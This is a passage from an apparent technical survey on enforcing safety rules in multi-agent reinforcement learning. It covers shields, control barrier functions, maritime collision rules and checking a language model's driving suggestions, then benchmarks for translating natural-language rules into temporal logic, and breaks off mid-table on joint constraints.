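Unlike SMALL's similarity scores, this number does not depend on how the rule is worded. It can also be used to penalize agents before they break the rule. If the designer penalizes any margin below 0.25, step 3 receives a penalty of 0.05 even though no robot has broken the rule yet. But the robustness of a whole run depends only on its worst moment, so robots that stay 0.7 metres apart for an hour score the same −0.3 as robots that come that close once. Penalizing each step separately avoids this. Formulas that mix units also need scaling, because the ∧ operator would otherwise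 compare 0.3 metres with 0.5 metres per second as if they were the same quantity.

Even an exact penalty only discourages violations. In *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2021) raised the penalty for collisions between two agents crossing small grid maps. When the agents learned independently, higher penalties did not reliably prevent collisions, and on two of the four maps the agents stopped trying to reach their targets. They also tested CQ-learning, an algorithm that takes the other agent into account when the two might conflict. It led to far fewer collisions at a modest penalty, but could not guarantee that there would be none.

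### How a shield finds the safe actions

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues therefore adapted shields from single-agent learning. They build a shield in five steps.

1. Translate the formula into an automaton, a diagram of states that follows events step by step and enters a bad state as soon as the rule breaks.
2. Write a coarse model of the environment that lists which situations can follow each joint action.
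3. Combine the two, so that each state records both the situation and the status of the rule.
4. Find the winning region, the set of states from which the agents can keep the rule for ever, whatever the environment does. To do this, start with every state in which the rule is unbroken, delete those from which no joint action is sure to stay in the set, and repeat until there is nothing left to delete.
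5. While the agents act, let through joint actions that stay in the winning region and replace the others.

A shield can enforce only rules whose violation happens at a definite moment, so a rule such as "the car eventually returns to the left lane" needs a deadline.

#### Two robots in an aisle

Two robots face each other in a narrow aisle made of grid cells. A robot at rest can stay or start driving forwards, one cell per step. A rolling robot has to cover one more cell, after which it can be at rest or still rolling. The robots collide if they enter the same cell or try to swap cells.

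The automaton needs only two states, "no collision yet" and "collision". The model tracks how many empty cells separate the robots and how many robots are rolling. In the first pass, the procedure deletes the states with one rolling robot and no empty cell, and those with two rolling robots and fewer than two empty cells. The second pass deletes nothing more, so the winning region contains every state with at least one empty cell for each rolling robot.

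Now suppose both robots are at rest with three empty cells between them.

| Blue | Orange | Empty cells afterwards | Robots rolling | Shield's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays | Stays | 3 | 0 | Allow |
| Starts | Stays | 2 | 1 | Allow |
| Stays | Starts | 2 | 1 | Allow |
| Starts | Starts | 1 | 2 | Block |

The last joint action leaves one empty cell between the robots, and both must enter that cell on the next step. A program that checked only for immediate collisions would allow this action because the collision would happen one step later.

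*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes two ways to apply a shield. Pre-shielding limits the agent's choices to safe actions, while post-shielding lets the agent choose and then replaces an unsafe choice. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues use post-shielding. Their shield changes as few agents' actions as possible, so if both robots try to start, it needs to stop only one. It also penalises the agents whose actions it changed.

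### One shield or several

A centralised shield checks the whole team's joint action. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues tested one on the four grid maps, each with two agents trained by CQ-learning. They also tested factored shields, each monitoring a three-by-three block of cells. To cross into another block, an agent must request to leave one shield and join the next, and it stays where it is if either shield rejects the request.

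| Map | Collisions, no shield | Reward, no shield | Reward, centralised | Reward, factored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 0.4 | 89.5 | 93.9 | 93.7 |
| Pentagon | 0.2 | 89.0 | 88.4 | 84.9 |
| MIT | 0.9 | 30.4 | 73.9 | 38.0 |
| SUNY | 0.3 | 84.8 | 88.4 | 83.8 |

Agents with either kind of shield had no collisions. The centralised shield also increased reward on three maps, perhaps because the agents no longer wasted training on collisions. On the MIT map, agents with factored shields earned only about half as much reward as those with the centralised shield, although the paper describes the two kinds as leading to policies of similar quality. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues suggest that waiting to switch shields can delay the agents.

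Factored shields can handle more agents than centralised ones. With five actions each, two agents have 25 joint actions, four have 625, and ten have almost ten million. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues could not build a centralised shield for more than two agents on these maps. With factored shields, four agents completed 20,000 training episodes in each of two navigation tasks without a collision. Unshielded agents collided about 207 times in one task and 14,419 times in the other, but they earned more reward in the second task.

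Factored shields still need someone who knows the environment to divide it up sensibly, and each shield can monitor only a limited number of agents. They also rely on a default action that is always safe, in this case staying put. The rolling robots in the aisle and a car on a motorway have no such action.

### Shields without communication

A centralised shield requires every agent's intended action as input. *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2022) shows how to split it into individual shields that work without communication. Because the agents don't coordinate their choices, every combination of actions that the individual shields allow must be safe.

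The algorithm from Melcer and colleagues begins with one safe joint action and tries to add individual actions one at a time. In the aisle, it might begin with both robots staying. It can then let blue start, because that is safe while orange stays. It rejects letting orange start too, because both robots could then start at once. Blue now has what Melcer and colleagues call "right of way", and orange must wait.

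Each agent must also be able to update its own shield without seeing what the others did. Melcer and colleagues give the example of agents that control separate water valves. Water sometimes fails to flow through an open valve, so an agent that sees no flow cannot tell whether a teammate has closed theirs. If the next set of safe actions depends on whether the teammate's valve is closed, the agent does not know which actions are safe.

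Agents with these individual shields performed about as well as agents with a centralised one and never broke the safety rule. In a later summary, Melcer (2024) reports no collisions in training or evaluation on grid worlds, including one with momentum, compared with thousands during training without a shield. The algorithm removes the need for communication, but it starts from a centralised shield, which still has to be built. It also assumes that every agent can work out the safety-relevant situation for itself. *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2024) addresses the harder case in which agents observe different things.

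#### Promises between agents

Right of way depends on the order in which the algorithm tries actions, not on what is best for the team. If orange is carrying the urgent delivery, giving blue priority is safe but delays that delivery needlessly. A stricter way of dividing the shield would allow an action only if it is safe whatever the teammates do, but this would stop both robots from starting.

Agents can do better if they can rely on one another. Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024), in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, use assume-guarantee reasoning, in which one agent's shield assumes that another agent will behave in a certain way, and that agent's shield guarantees it. Their method puts the agents in an order, and each may rely only on those before it. This suits a line of cars, where each driver depends on the car in front, but not two agents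 that depend on each other.

*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, June 2026) removes the need for an order. Its method gives the team a contract with one obligation per agent, written in temporal logic. A program certifies the contract if the obligations together imply the team's safety rule and the agents can keep all of them from the start, each choosing from its own list of allowed actions. The agents can soundly rely on each other's obligations because the program checks them all at once.

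In one of their environments, two agents hold doors open by standing on pressure plates while a third, the runner, goes through. The rule is that the runner must always have a way back until it reaches the goal. Without promises, a holder might step off its plate at any time, so a cautious shield never lets the runner enter a doorway. Under the contract, the holders promise to stay on their plates until the runner reaches the goal, so the runner can go through safely.

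During training, the system tries the certified contracts and increasingly uses those that earn the most reward. It switches contracts only between episodes, so every episode has a certified contract from start to finish. In the aisle, it could try both orders and learn which robot should go first.

Adalat and colleagues tested six environments, each with two or three learning agents. In three of them, no ordinary decentralised shield could enforce the chosen rule. In the other three, contracts increased reward to nearly the level of agents with centralised control. Their program examined up to 12,001 candidate contracts per environment and certified between 1 and 390. The door environment had only one certified contract, so its results show the value of promises but not of choosing between contracts.

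The method can recover the best safe behaviour only if some certified contract allows it. This depends partly on the vocabulary people supply, because the program cannot propose "stay on your plate" unless someone has defined a proposition for leaving the plate. The reported training times exclude the time needed to build the contract library.

### Control barrier functions

Shields of this kind need a finite list of states and actions, whereas real robots move continuously. Control barrier functions avoid the list. A designer chooses a function h that is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones, then requires

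hₜ₊₁ ≥ (1 − α) hₜ

with α between 0 and 1. For two robots that must stay a metre apart, h could be their distance minus 1. If they are 3 metres apart and α is 0.5, h is 2 and may fall no lower than 1 on the next step, so the robots must still be at least 2 metres apart. They can get closer and closer to the limit without crossing it. When an agent proposes an action that would break the condition, the controller substitutes the nearest action that satisfies it. Such an action has to exist, so for fast or heavy robots h must also take braking into account.

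Krasowski and Althoff (2024), in *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea*, describe earlier work that derived barrier functions from temporal logic but could not handle moving obstacles outside the system's control, such as other traffic. Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control*, say that control-theoretic methods also tend to make agents overcautious. In their system, a learned policy coordinates the agents while a lower-level controller enforces the safety limits. They report almost perfect safety rates and generalisation to different numbers of agents and obstacles.

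### Collision rules at sea

Krasowski and Althoff used a shield to enforce the international regulations for preventing collisions at sea. When two ships are on a collision course, the regulations usually require one to give way by changing course and the other to hold its course and speed. If they meet head-on, both must turn right.

Krasowski and Althoff wrote these rules in temporal logic and built a diagram of the possible encounters, which determines the actions a learning agent may choose from. If no ship is on a collision course, the agent can choose any action. If it must hold its course, it has only one action available. If it must give way, a search finds turns of at least 20 degrees that resolve the encounter, and the agent chooses among them. An emergency controller takes over if the other ship could hit the agent's ship within three minutes.

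The agents trained on artificial encounters and were tested on 600 new ones. Some learned with the shield, some without it, and some received it only after training. One group trained without the shield had a reward that penalised risky behaviour under the regulations.

| Agent | Reached goal | Collided | Rule violations per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 86.8% | 3.13% | 2.65 |
| No shield, rules in the reward | 90.7% | 2.85% | 2.24 |
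| Shield added after training | 44.0% | 0% | 0 |
| Rules in the reward, shield added after training | 47.6% | 0% | 0 |
| Shield during training and testing | 86.3% | 0% | 0 |

Putting the rules in the reward barely reduced violations. Adding the shield after training prevented them but roughly halved the agents' success rate, probably because the shield forced them into situations they had rarely seen. Agents that learned with the shield reached the goal almost as often as ordinary agents. On 49 encounters from real traffic off the US coast, adding the shield after training reduced success much less, but these encounters were easier.

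The proof shows that the ship follows the rules in ordinary encounters, but not that it can never collide. The regulations require ships to minimise risk in an emergency but do not define how, so Krasowski and Althoff could not formally verify the emergency manoeuvre. They observed no collisions, but the other ship in the artificial encounters held a nearly constant course and speed. The method covers only two ships because, with three, the regulations can require a ship to hold its course for one neighbour and turn for another.

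### Checking a language model's driving

A shield does not depend on how the agent chooses its actions, so it can also check a language model. In *SanDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025), GPT-4o reads a description of the traffic and suggests three driving actions, such as "accelerate and move to the right lane", in order of preference. A program turns each action into a temporal formula and can add formulas for German traffic rules.

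SanDRA then uses reachability analysis to calculate the set of states the car could reach over the next few seconds while satisfying the formula and avoiding other vehicles. If this set becomes empty at any point, the car cannot carry out the action safely, and SanDRA tries the next suggestion. If all three fail, the car performs a fail-safe manoeuvre, usually hard braking. The exact set is generally infeasible to calculate, so SanDRA uses a slightly larger one. An empty set therefore proves that an action is unsafe, but a non-empty set does not by itself prove that the car can carry out the action. The safety argument therefore also depends on the fail-safe manoeuvre.

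In one test, the car was approaching a junction and the user had asked it to drive faster. GPT-4o's first two suggestions led to collisions. The third, to slow down and stay in lane, was safe but not legal. The car was already too close to the vehicle in front and could not restore a safe distance without braking abruptly, which was against the rules.

Lin and colleagues compared SanDRA with DiLu, an earlier language-model driver, on a simulated motorway. Other cars were assumed either to hold their speed (the "likely" prediction below) or to do anything physically plausible. The results are for the hardest of three settings, with runs of 30 steps.

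| System | Runs without a collision | Steps that met every rule | Fail-safe steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu | 53.3% | 8.0 | – |
| SanDRA, likely prediction | 73.3% | 10.9 | 6.8% |
| SanDRA, likely prediction, traffic rules | 96.7% | 19.9 | 25.0% |
| SanDRA, all plausible movements | 100% | 14.1 | 7.4% |
| SanDRA, all plausible movements, traffic rules | 100% | 20.9 | 26.9% |

Preparing for every plausible movement prevented all collisions, but the best version still broke a traffic rule in almost a third of its steps. Many runs began with the car too close to the one in front, which contributed to these violations and explains much of the braking. In the easiest setting, SanDRA had more collisions than DiLu when it used the likely prediction and no traffic rules, so how well the check prevents collisions depends on the predictions it uses.

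Including the traffic rules in GPT-4o's prompt made little difference, so the safety came from the safety check, and GPT-4o contributed a preference among actions. The check took 0.03 seconds on average, while GPT-4o took more than 5 seconds to answer. Checking all 12 possible actions was also faster than asking GPT-4o.

### What the guarantees depend on

All these guarantees assume that the formula is correct. If the written rule was "keep a safe distance" and the formula forbids only collisions, the two robots can stop with their bumpers almost touching and the shield will not intervene.

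The environment model must also be accurate, or at least include everything that can happen. Suppose the aisle floor is wet and a rolling robot needs two cells to stop. The shield still allows two rolling robots with two empty cells between them, and they collide. A coarse model is enough for a shield only if its simplifications don't leave out a danger.

A shield can also fail because of sensor errors. Both robots can safely start at once with four empty cells but not with three. If a sensor reports four when there are three, the shield lets both start, and a collision becomes unavoidable. Krasowski and Althoff explicitly assume that the agent observes the other ship without measurement errors. Engineers can add safety margins for such errors, but larger margins leave the agents fewer actions.

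### Larger teams and new wording

Critics object that shields scale poorly and are hard to adapt when someone rewords a rule. The first complaint is well founded for centralised shields. Factored shields reduce the problem when agents affect only their neighbours. *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Lyu and Dolan, 2023) builds shields while the agents are running, so nobody has to prepare for every arrangement beforehand. These shields split and merge as agents move apart and come together. But ElSayed-Aly and colleagues tested at most four agents and Adalat and colleagues at most three, far fewer than the number of vehicles on a busy motorway.

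A shield is easier to adapt when the new rule uses only terms that the system can already measure. An engineer can then edit the formula and rebuild the shield. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues built each of their shields in under two minutes. SanDRA checks formulas while driving, so it can use a new one without retraining. A rule with an unfamiliar term, such as "emergency vehicle", needs a new definition and perhaps a new sensor. SMALL accepts a new natural-language rule more easily, though its descriptor would need a similar update.

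The agents may also need retraining, because a new rule could disrupt agents that learned under the old one, much as adding the shield late disrupted the agents in the maritime study.

In *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Melcer, Amato and Tripakis tried to do without a formula or an environment model. Their agents learn which actions are safe from violations during training. The method greatly reduced violations in a grid world and a cooking game, but it does not guarantee zero violations, and it assumes that the agents always have a safe action available. The environment also has to report each violation, so somebody still has to supply a check that detects when an agent breaks the rule.

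## How often the translation is right, and what errors do

Shields and predicted costs both depend on how accurately a sentence is translated into a formula or a cost. Researchers have measured this accuracy much more often for formulas than for costs. Reported scores range from under 10% to 100%, partly because researchers count different things as errors.

### Four kinds of error

Take the rule "If the light is red, the car must stop within three seconds." A correct translation is G(red → F[0,3] stopped).

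| Error | Example | What can detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid syntax | G(red → F[0,3 stopped, with brackets missing | A parser |
| Wrong meaning | G(red ∧ F[0,3] stopped), which requires the light always to be red | Comparison with a correct formula |
| Wrong grounding | The correct formula, with "red" connected to the light for the next lane | Comparison with the correct measurements |
| Wrong sentence | The correct formula, when the author wanted the car to stop before the junction and forgot to say so | Only the author |

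Syntax errors are the least serious, because a parser catches them immediately and a program can prevent them by limiting the model to symbols the grammar allows. But valid syntax is weak evidence of correct meaning. The system in *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) produced valid formulas for 93.7% of its test sentences, yet only 27.8% of its outputs had the same meaning as the reference formula. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given five examples, the corresponding figures were 79.8% and 15.4%.

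Many errors of meaning concern timing. In *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o 112 requirements from two aerospace systems, and it translated 49 correctly. In one case, its formula required an output at the exact moment the system entered a mode, although the original requirement did not. Later checks can all miss an error like this. According to the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a program that checks an unsafe plan against a wrong formula can report no violation, which gives false assurance.

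### Matching the text and matching the meaning

The simplest way to score a translation is to compare its text with a reference formula, but this rejects many correct answers. For "keep in the left lane unless overtaking", G(¬left → overtaking) and G(left ∨ overtaking) forbid the same behaviour, but if one is the reference, a text comparison marks the other wrong.

Two formulas are logically equivalent if every possible sequence of events satisfies both or neither. Programs such as Spot can check this by converting the formulas into automata and searching for a sequence that satisfies only one of them. This test is fairer but gives no partial credit, so a formula that is wrong in one rare situation scores zero, the same as one that forbids the car to move.

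The choice of test can change which system looks best. In *ReasonSTL*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small, 4-billion-parameter model to write signal temporal logic. The model uses ordinary programs for arithmetic, such as converting 10,000 feet to 3,048 metres, 200 knots to 102.89 metres per second and half an hour to 1,800 seconds. Ye and colleagues compared its formulas with reference formulas piece by piece, allowing for reordered terms and small numerical differences. People then judged a sample of 100 English cases by meaning.

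| System | Correct by automatic matching | Correct by human judgement |
|---|---|---|
| ReasonSTL | 51% | 53% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 31% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 26% | 53% |

ReasonSTL appears to be twice as accurate as Claude Opus 4.7 when measured by automatic matching, but human judges found them equally accurate. ReasonSTL had learned to write formulas in the benchmark's form, while the larger models often expressed the same meaning differently or used other names for the measurements.

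On about 200 requirements that people wrote without templates, the three systems scored between 51% and 54%. They therefore got about half of the formulas wrong for rules with units and deadlines, which most traffic rules need. On DeepSTL, an older benchmark whose sentences were generated from a grammar, a simpler version of Ye and colleagues' model scored 81.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 66.0%, both measured by automatic matching.

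### Grounding

Even an equivalence test may not measure grounding, which is the linking of phrases to the things they refer to. Many systems replace each phrase that names something measurable with a placeholder, and researchers score the formula with the placeholders in place. "Find the bookbag, then deliver it to shipping" becomes "prop1, then prop2", so a system can get full marks without linking "bookbag" to any object.

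*Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark that scores each stage of translation separately. It covers a warehouse, a search-and-rescue mission and traffic lights. Systems have to ground phrases by matching them to a fixed vocabulary. In the warehouse, for example, "long chair" should become "bench" and "glass for alcoholic beverage" should become "wine_glass". The best system, NL2TL, translated every sentence correctly in all three settings when given the placeholders. When it also had to find and ground the phrases, its scores fell to between 46% and 60%.

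Those lower scores may still be too high. NL2TL scored 46% overall in the warehouse, which is odd because the best grounding method matched all the phrases in a sentence correctly only 13% of the time there. The overall scores seem to come from an easier test, since eight of the nine in the paper are identical to the scores on that test. A formula passes it by accepting one example of good behaviour and rejecting one example of bad behaviour, so a formula about the wrong object can pass by luck.

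Later that year, *GinSign* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) solved most of the problem on the same benchmark. Its model first chooses an action, such as "deliver", and then chooses only among objects or places of the kinds that action applies to. After grounding, between 93.4% and 98.3% of its formulas were equivalent to the reference, compared with between 38.8% and 73.6% for Lang2LTL, an earlier system that also grounds its formulas.

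The model performs worse when the vocabulary is new. When English and colleagues trained it on two of the settings and tested it on the third, its F1 score for choosing objects and places was between 61% and 73%, compared with more than 90% on settings it had seen in training.

These benchmarks also test only the easier part of grounding, matching a phrase to a name on a list. For rule 264, a system would be marked correct for matching "overtaking" to a proposition called "passing". Somebody would still have to define "passing", and the scores don't measure whether that definition is sensible.

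### The newest scores

*Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, published by Schön, Banse and colleagues in November 2026, is the most recent comparison. They wanted a translator that could run on a robot without an internet connection. Their model answers questions with fixed options, such as whether the robot must avoid some place and which place it is, instead of generating a formula as text. A program then assembles the answers into a formula. For more deeply nested rules, the model fills in the formula one level at a time. They also tested large language models for reference and counted a formula as correct only if Spot showed it was equivalent to the intended one.

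| Benchmark | Schön and colleagues' translator | Best small language model | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot errands, with places and objects not known in advance | 80.0% | 80.1% | 88.5% | 91.0% |
| Formula structures absent from the training data | 66.3% | 52.2% | 73.3% | 74.0% |
| Commands for a mine rover | 95.4% | 83.6% | 96.2% | 97.2% |

The rover commands follow eleven families of patterns that Schön and colleagues defined, and use 36 propositions fixed in advance. This limited variety probably explains much of the high accuracy, so the result is encouraging for a warehouse whose rules are all of a few familiar kinds. The second benchmark uses nested formulas about colours, which are harder to translate than most safety rules and less natural.

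Schön and colleagues' translator always produces a valid formula, but if a rule needs a pattern that is missing from the list of questions, the translator cannot express the rule and may return a formula with a different meaning. They therefore estimate separately how many of the intended formulas their questions can express. For the robot errands, the estimate is 674 out of 678.

In *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026) found that models failed more often when the correct formula had more deeply nested temporal operators or needed a larger automaton. Sentence length predicted failure less consistently. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) describe a requirement with many propositions that they had rated as hard. Every model translated it perfectly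 because its phrasing closely followed the structure of the formula. A short sentence can still be hard to translate if it leaves a lot unsaid, as "Keep in the left lane unless overtaking" does.

### When the benchmark is wrong

Some apparent errors are disagreements about what a sentence means. In *NEUROSTAR*, Saha, Woodlief and colleagues (2026) examined four datasets commonly used to test translators. Some contained ambiguous sentences with only one accepted answer, such as "First go to AP1, then proceed to AP2 and stay there", where AP1 and AP2 are places. The reference formula lets the robot pass through AP2 before it reaches AP1, but Saha and colleagues argue that the word "first" rules this out. In another of the datasets, 76 of the 100 test examples also appeared in the training data.

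They removed 60 sentences of this kind from two datasets, almost a third of the examples. The accuracy of ordinary prompting with five worked examples then rose from 86.2% to 93.4% on one dataset and from 76.5% to 97.4% on the other. Their system, NeuroSTAR, reached 96.4% and 100%. The removed sentences may also have been harder in other ways, but translating short, unambiguous sentences now seems close to solved.

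NeuroSTAR asks two language models for two candidate formulas each and converts all four into automata. It then looks for sequences of events that some candidates allow and others forbid. A language model judges whether each sequence agrees with the original sentence, and the candidates are revised until they largely agree with one another. Saha and colleagues reason that judging one sequence is easier than writing a formula.

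Real laws are much harder to translate than the benchmark sentences. Saha and colleagues translated 108 sections of Virginia's driving code, which average 273 words, compared with 9 words in one of the benchmarks. The four initial candidate translations all had the same meaning for 87% of the benchmark sentences, but for only 25% of the legal sections.

Nobody had written correct formulas for these laws, so Saha and colleagues took the shortest sequence of events that each formula forbids and asked reviewers whether the law forbids it too. Reviewers said it did for 89 of the 106 formulas assessed, or 84%. Saha and colleagues acknowledge that a correct formula must pass this test, but that passing doesn't show the rest of the formula is right.

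The reviewers' test checks only behaviour the formula forbids, so it cannot reveal rules that are too lenient. To find those, somebody also has to examine behaviour the formula allows. One of Saha and colleagues' own examples is too lenient in this way. Virginia requires drivers to pull over for an approaching emergency vehicle "as quickly as traffic and highway conditions permit". NeuroSTAR's formula requires that the car eventually be stopped at the edge of the road and stay there until the vehicle is no longer approaching. Saha and colleagues present this as a strength, but "eventually" sets no deadline. A driver could block an ambulance for a mile, park by the roadside ten minutes later and still satisfy the formula, because the ambulance would no longer be approaching.

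### Asking the author

Comparing a translation with a reference formula cannot show that the person who wrote the rule wrote the wrong sentence. Some sentences also have no recoverable meaning. In *LTLGuard*, Andresel, Mateis and colleagues (2026) found a benchmark requirement containing the words "if is exceeds, it allow two timestamps to recover", which they could not interpret even with the reference formula. In cases like these, a system has to check with the rule's writer.

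#### Editable pieces

*nl2spec* (Cosler, Hahn and colleagues, 2023) shows the user which part of the sentence produced which part of the formula. For the lane rule, the system might pair "keep in the left lane" with G left and "unless overtaking" with ∨ overtaking. A user who sees that the exception is missing can add it without rewriting the rest. In a user study, people could efficiently formalise ambiguous sentences with the system.

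This works best for people who can read short temporal logic formulas. It also cannot reveal what both the sentence and the formula leave out, such as the instruction to stop before the junction.

#### Several readings

Fushimi, Serizawa and colleagues (2026), in *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic*, keep more than one translation when the grammar of a sentence allows it. Their example is "Within 10 seconds, reach B or reach C while avoiding A." The robot may have to avoid A only if it goes to C, or whichever place it goes to:

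Only on the way to C: F[0,10] B ∨ (F[0,10] C ∧ G[0,10] ¬A)

In either case: F[0,10] (B ∨ C) ∧ G[0,10] ¬A

A robot that drives through A to reach B satisfies only the first formula. The system finds several ways to parse the sentence, builds a formula from each, merges duplicates and ranks the results. It can then plan a route for each formula and show the routes to the user, who can choose between them without understanding the logic. The ranking is based on the parser's estimate of how grammatically plausible each parse is, so a high score is only weak evidence of what the user wanted.

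If nobody is available to choose a reading, a cautious system could enforce the stricter one, since any route that always avoids A and reaches B or C satisfies both formulas. But sometimes no route satisfies every reading. Saha and colleagues quote an instruction that mentions two places and then tells the robot to "enter and remain there", though the robot cannot remain in both.

The method handles ambiguity from sentence structure but not from vague words, so "keep a safe distance" would produce one formula with the distance still undefined.

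#### Asking for help at a chosen confidence level

Asking the user about every rule would defeat much of the purpose of automatic translation. *ConformalNL2LTL* (Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a statistical method called conformal prediction to decide when the system is uncertain enough to ask.

Their system builds a formula one symbol at a time. At each step, it asks a language model the same question several times and records how often each answer appears. Beforehand, the researchers run the system on a set of calibration commands whose correct formulas they know. For each command, they find the step at which the correct answer was least frequent and define

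score = 1 − the lowest frequency of the correct answer

A high score means that the correct answer appeared rarely in at least one step of the translation. Suppose there are 99 calibration commands and the user wants 90% of translations to be correct. The method sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the 90th. If that score is 0.7, the system keeps every answer that appears at least 30% of the time.

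If the model outputs "always" eight times out of ten and "eventually" twice, only "always" passes the threshold, so the system uses it. If the split is six to four, both pass, and the system queries a second language model and then, if necessary, the user. In experiments, success rates reached 99% on new commands. Adding the second model reduced the share of formulas that needed the user's help from 36.5% to 4%.

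The guarantee is that

P(φ ≡ ξ) ≥ 1 − α

where ξ is a new command, φ is the formula the system produces, and α is the error rate the user has chosen. The probability is an average over commands from the same source as the calibration commands. It says nothing about any particular command, and errors may be concentrated in one kind. With α at 0.1, the system could misread every rule containing "unless", as long as such rules made up less than a tenth of the total.

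The guarantee also assumes that the user answers correctly when asked. It would not carry over from robot errands to traffic law without new calibration data, although Sundarsingh and colleagues report good results on some commands that differ from the calibration set. "Correct" here means correct according to whoever labelled the calibration commands. Saha and colleagues found the lenient reading of "first" in a dataset from this project, among others. If a system were calibrated on those labels, its guarantee would apply to the lenient reading, even when the user meant the strict one.

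### What the error rates add up to

A set of rules is safe only if all the important ones are translated correctly. If each translation has a 90% chance of being correct and errors are independent, the chance that ten rules are all correct is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

| Accuracy per rule | All 10 rules correct | All 50 rules correct |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 60% | 8% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% |

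Real errors are unlikely to be independent. A model that mistranslates "unless" in one rule will probably do so in others, so a given set of rules is more likely to contain no errors than it would be if errors were independent. But even if all ten rules were right or wrong together, the chance of a correct set would be no better than 90%. For a long rulebook, somebody has to review the formulas, or at least test them on examples.

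Predicted costs fail differently, because the predictor makes a new prediction at every step. Lou and colleagues measured a recall of 98.0% and a precision of 89.8%. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 steps and breaks the rule in 50 of them. The predictor detects 0.98 × 50 = 49 violations and misses one. At 89.8% precision, it flags 49 / 0.898 ≈ 54.6 steps, so between five and six of the flags are false.

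These are good results, but precision depends on how often the agent breaks the rule, which training is meant to reduce. Suppose training reduces violations to 5 in 1,000 steps, while the predictor still catches 98% of violations and wrongly flags about 0.6% of harmless steps.

| | Early in training | Later |
|---|---|---|
| True violations | 50 | 5 |
| Detected | 49 | 4.9 |
| False alarms | 5.6 | 5.8 |
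| Precision | 90% | 46% |
| Total predicted cost | 54.6 | 10.7 |

More than half of the alarms are now false, and the predicted cost is twice the true cost. An agent with a budget of 8 would be well under budget, but the multiplier would keep rising because the predicted cost is 10.7. In practice the error rates would change too, since a better agent visits different places. Precision measured on one policy is therefore a poor guide to how the predictor will perform at the end of training.

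A wrong formula causes the same error every time the situation arises. This repetition does more harm until the formula is fixed, especially if a shield enforces it, but it also makes the error easier to reproduce and correct. People tend to notice when a formula is too strict, because the agents stop completing their tasks, but they may not notice that one is too lenient until there is an accident.

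### Why an imperfect cost can beat a correct one

Agents trained on predicted costs sometimes do better than agents trained on ground-truth costs, which suggests that prediction errors can help. Researchers have offered three explanations.

Lou and colleagues suggest that false alarms make agents cautious, but Wang and colleagues suggest that in SMALL, missed violations leave agents free to take risks that increase their reward. Dong and colleagues, who developed TTCT, point to feedback that arrives before a violation.

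False alarms could explain why agents commit fewer violations, but they would probably reduce reward. Missed violations could explain higher reward, but not greater safety. Earlier feedback could improve both reward and safety, because the agent would learn more from each episode. Reporting reward and true violations together would therefore rule out some of these explanations.

Researchers could also record the ground-truth cost at every training step without showing it to the agents. This would help them count false alarms and missed violations as the policy changes and see where they occur. None of the three papers seems to report these counts, which would still only show a correlation. To find the cause, researchers could train new agents on ground-truth costs and add one feature of the predicted costs at a time.

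| Explanation | Change to the ground-truth cost | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms cause caution | Add the predictor's false alarms | Fewer violations |
| Missed violations permit profitable risks | Remove the violations that the predictor missed | Higher reward, with at least as many violations |
| Earlier feedback makes learning easier | Spread each cost over the steps leading up to the violation | Fewer violations at similar reward |

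A false alarm can also be a useful early warning. If the predictor raises an alarm one step before the agent enters the lava, the alarm is false according to the rule but still warns the agent. Moving the same number of false alarms to random harmless steps would test whether they help as warnings or by making agents more cautious in general. General caution would be the better explanation if the agents remained just as safe, but if the benefit disappeared, the alarms must have helped because of where they occurred.

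Chance could also explain a small advantage in one environment. Lou and colleagues ran each method four times and Wang and colleagues three, so such an advantage could easily disappear with more runs. The advantage in TTCT is harder to attribute to chance, because it appeared with all three training algorithms in both tasks.

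## Rules that bind several agents at once

Some rules concern what robots do together, so a predictor or formula can be right about each robot individually and still miss a violation. "Stay out of the water" is an individual rule, which each robot keeps or breaks by itself. "Do not collide" and "give way to loaded robots" are pairwise rules, and checking them requires knowing what both robots are doing. "At most two robots in the corridor" is a team rule. Pairwise and team rules are joint constraints, because keeping them depends on more than one agent's actions.

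The wording of a rule doesn't always show whether the author meant it to apply to each agent or to the group. "Robots must not block the exit" looks like a rule for each robot, but three narrow robots side by side can block an exit that none could block alone.

### Three robots in a corridor

Suppose three robots share a warehouse with a corridor that can safely hold only two of them. Any one or two robots may be inside, but the team breaks the safety rule if all three are inside at once.

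SMALL predicts a cost from each agent's own description and adds up the costs. Here the description might be "Agent is in the corridor" whether the robot is alone or with two others, so even a perfect language model could not detect the violation from that text. In the table, each "Yes" from the judge counts as a cost of 1.

| Robots inside | Rule broken? | Total cost if the judge answers "No" | Total cost if it answers "Yes" | Total cost if each description includes the count |
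|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
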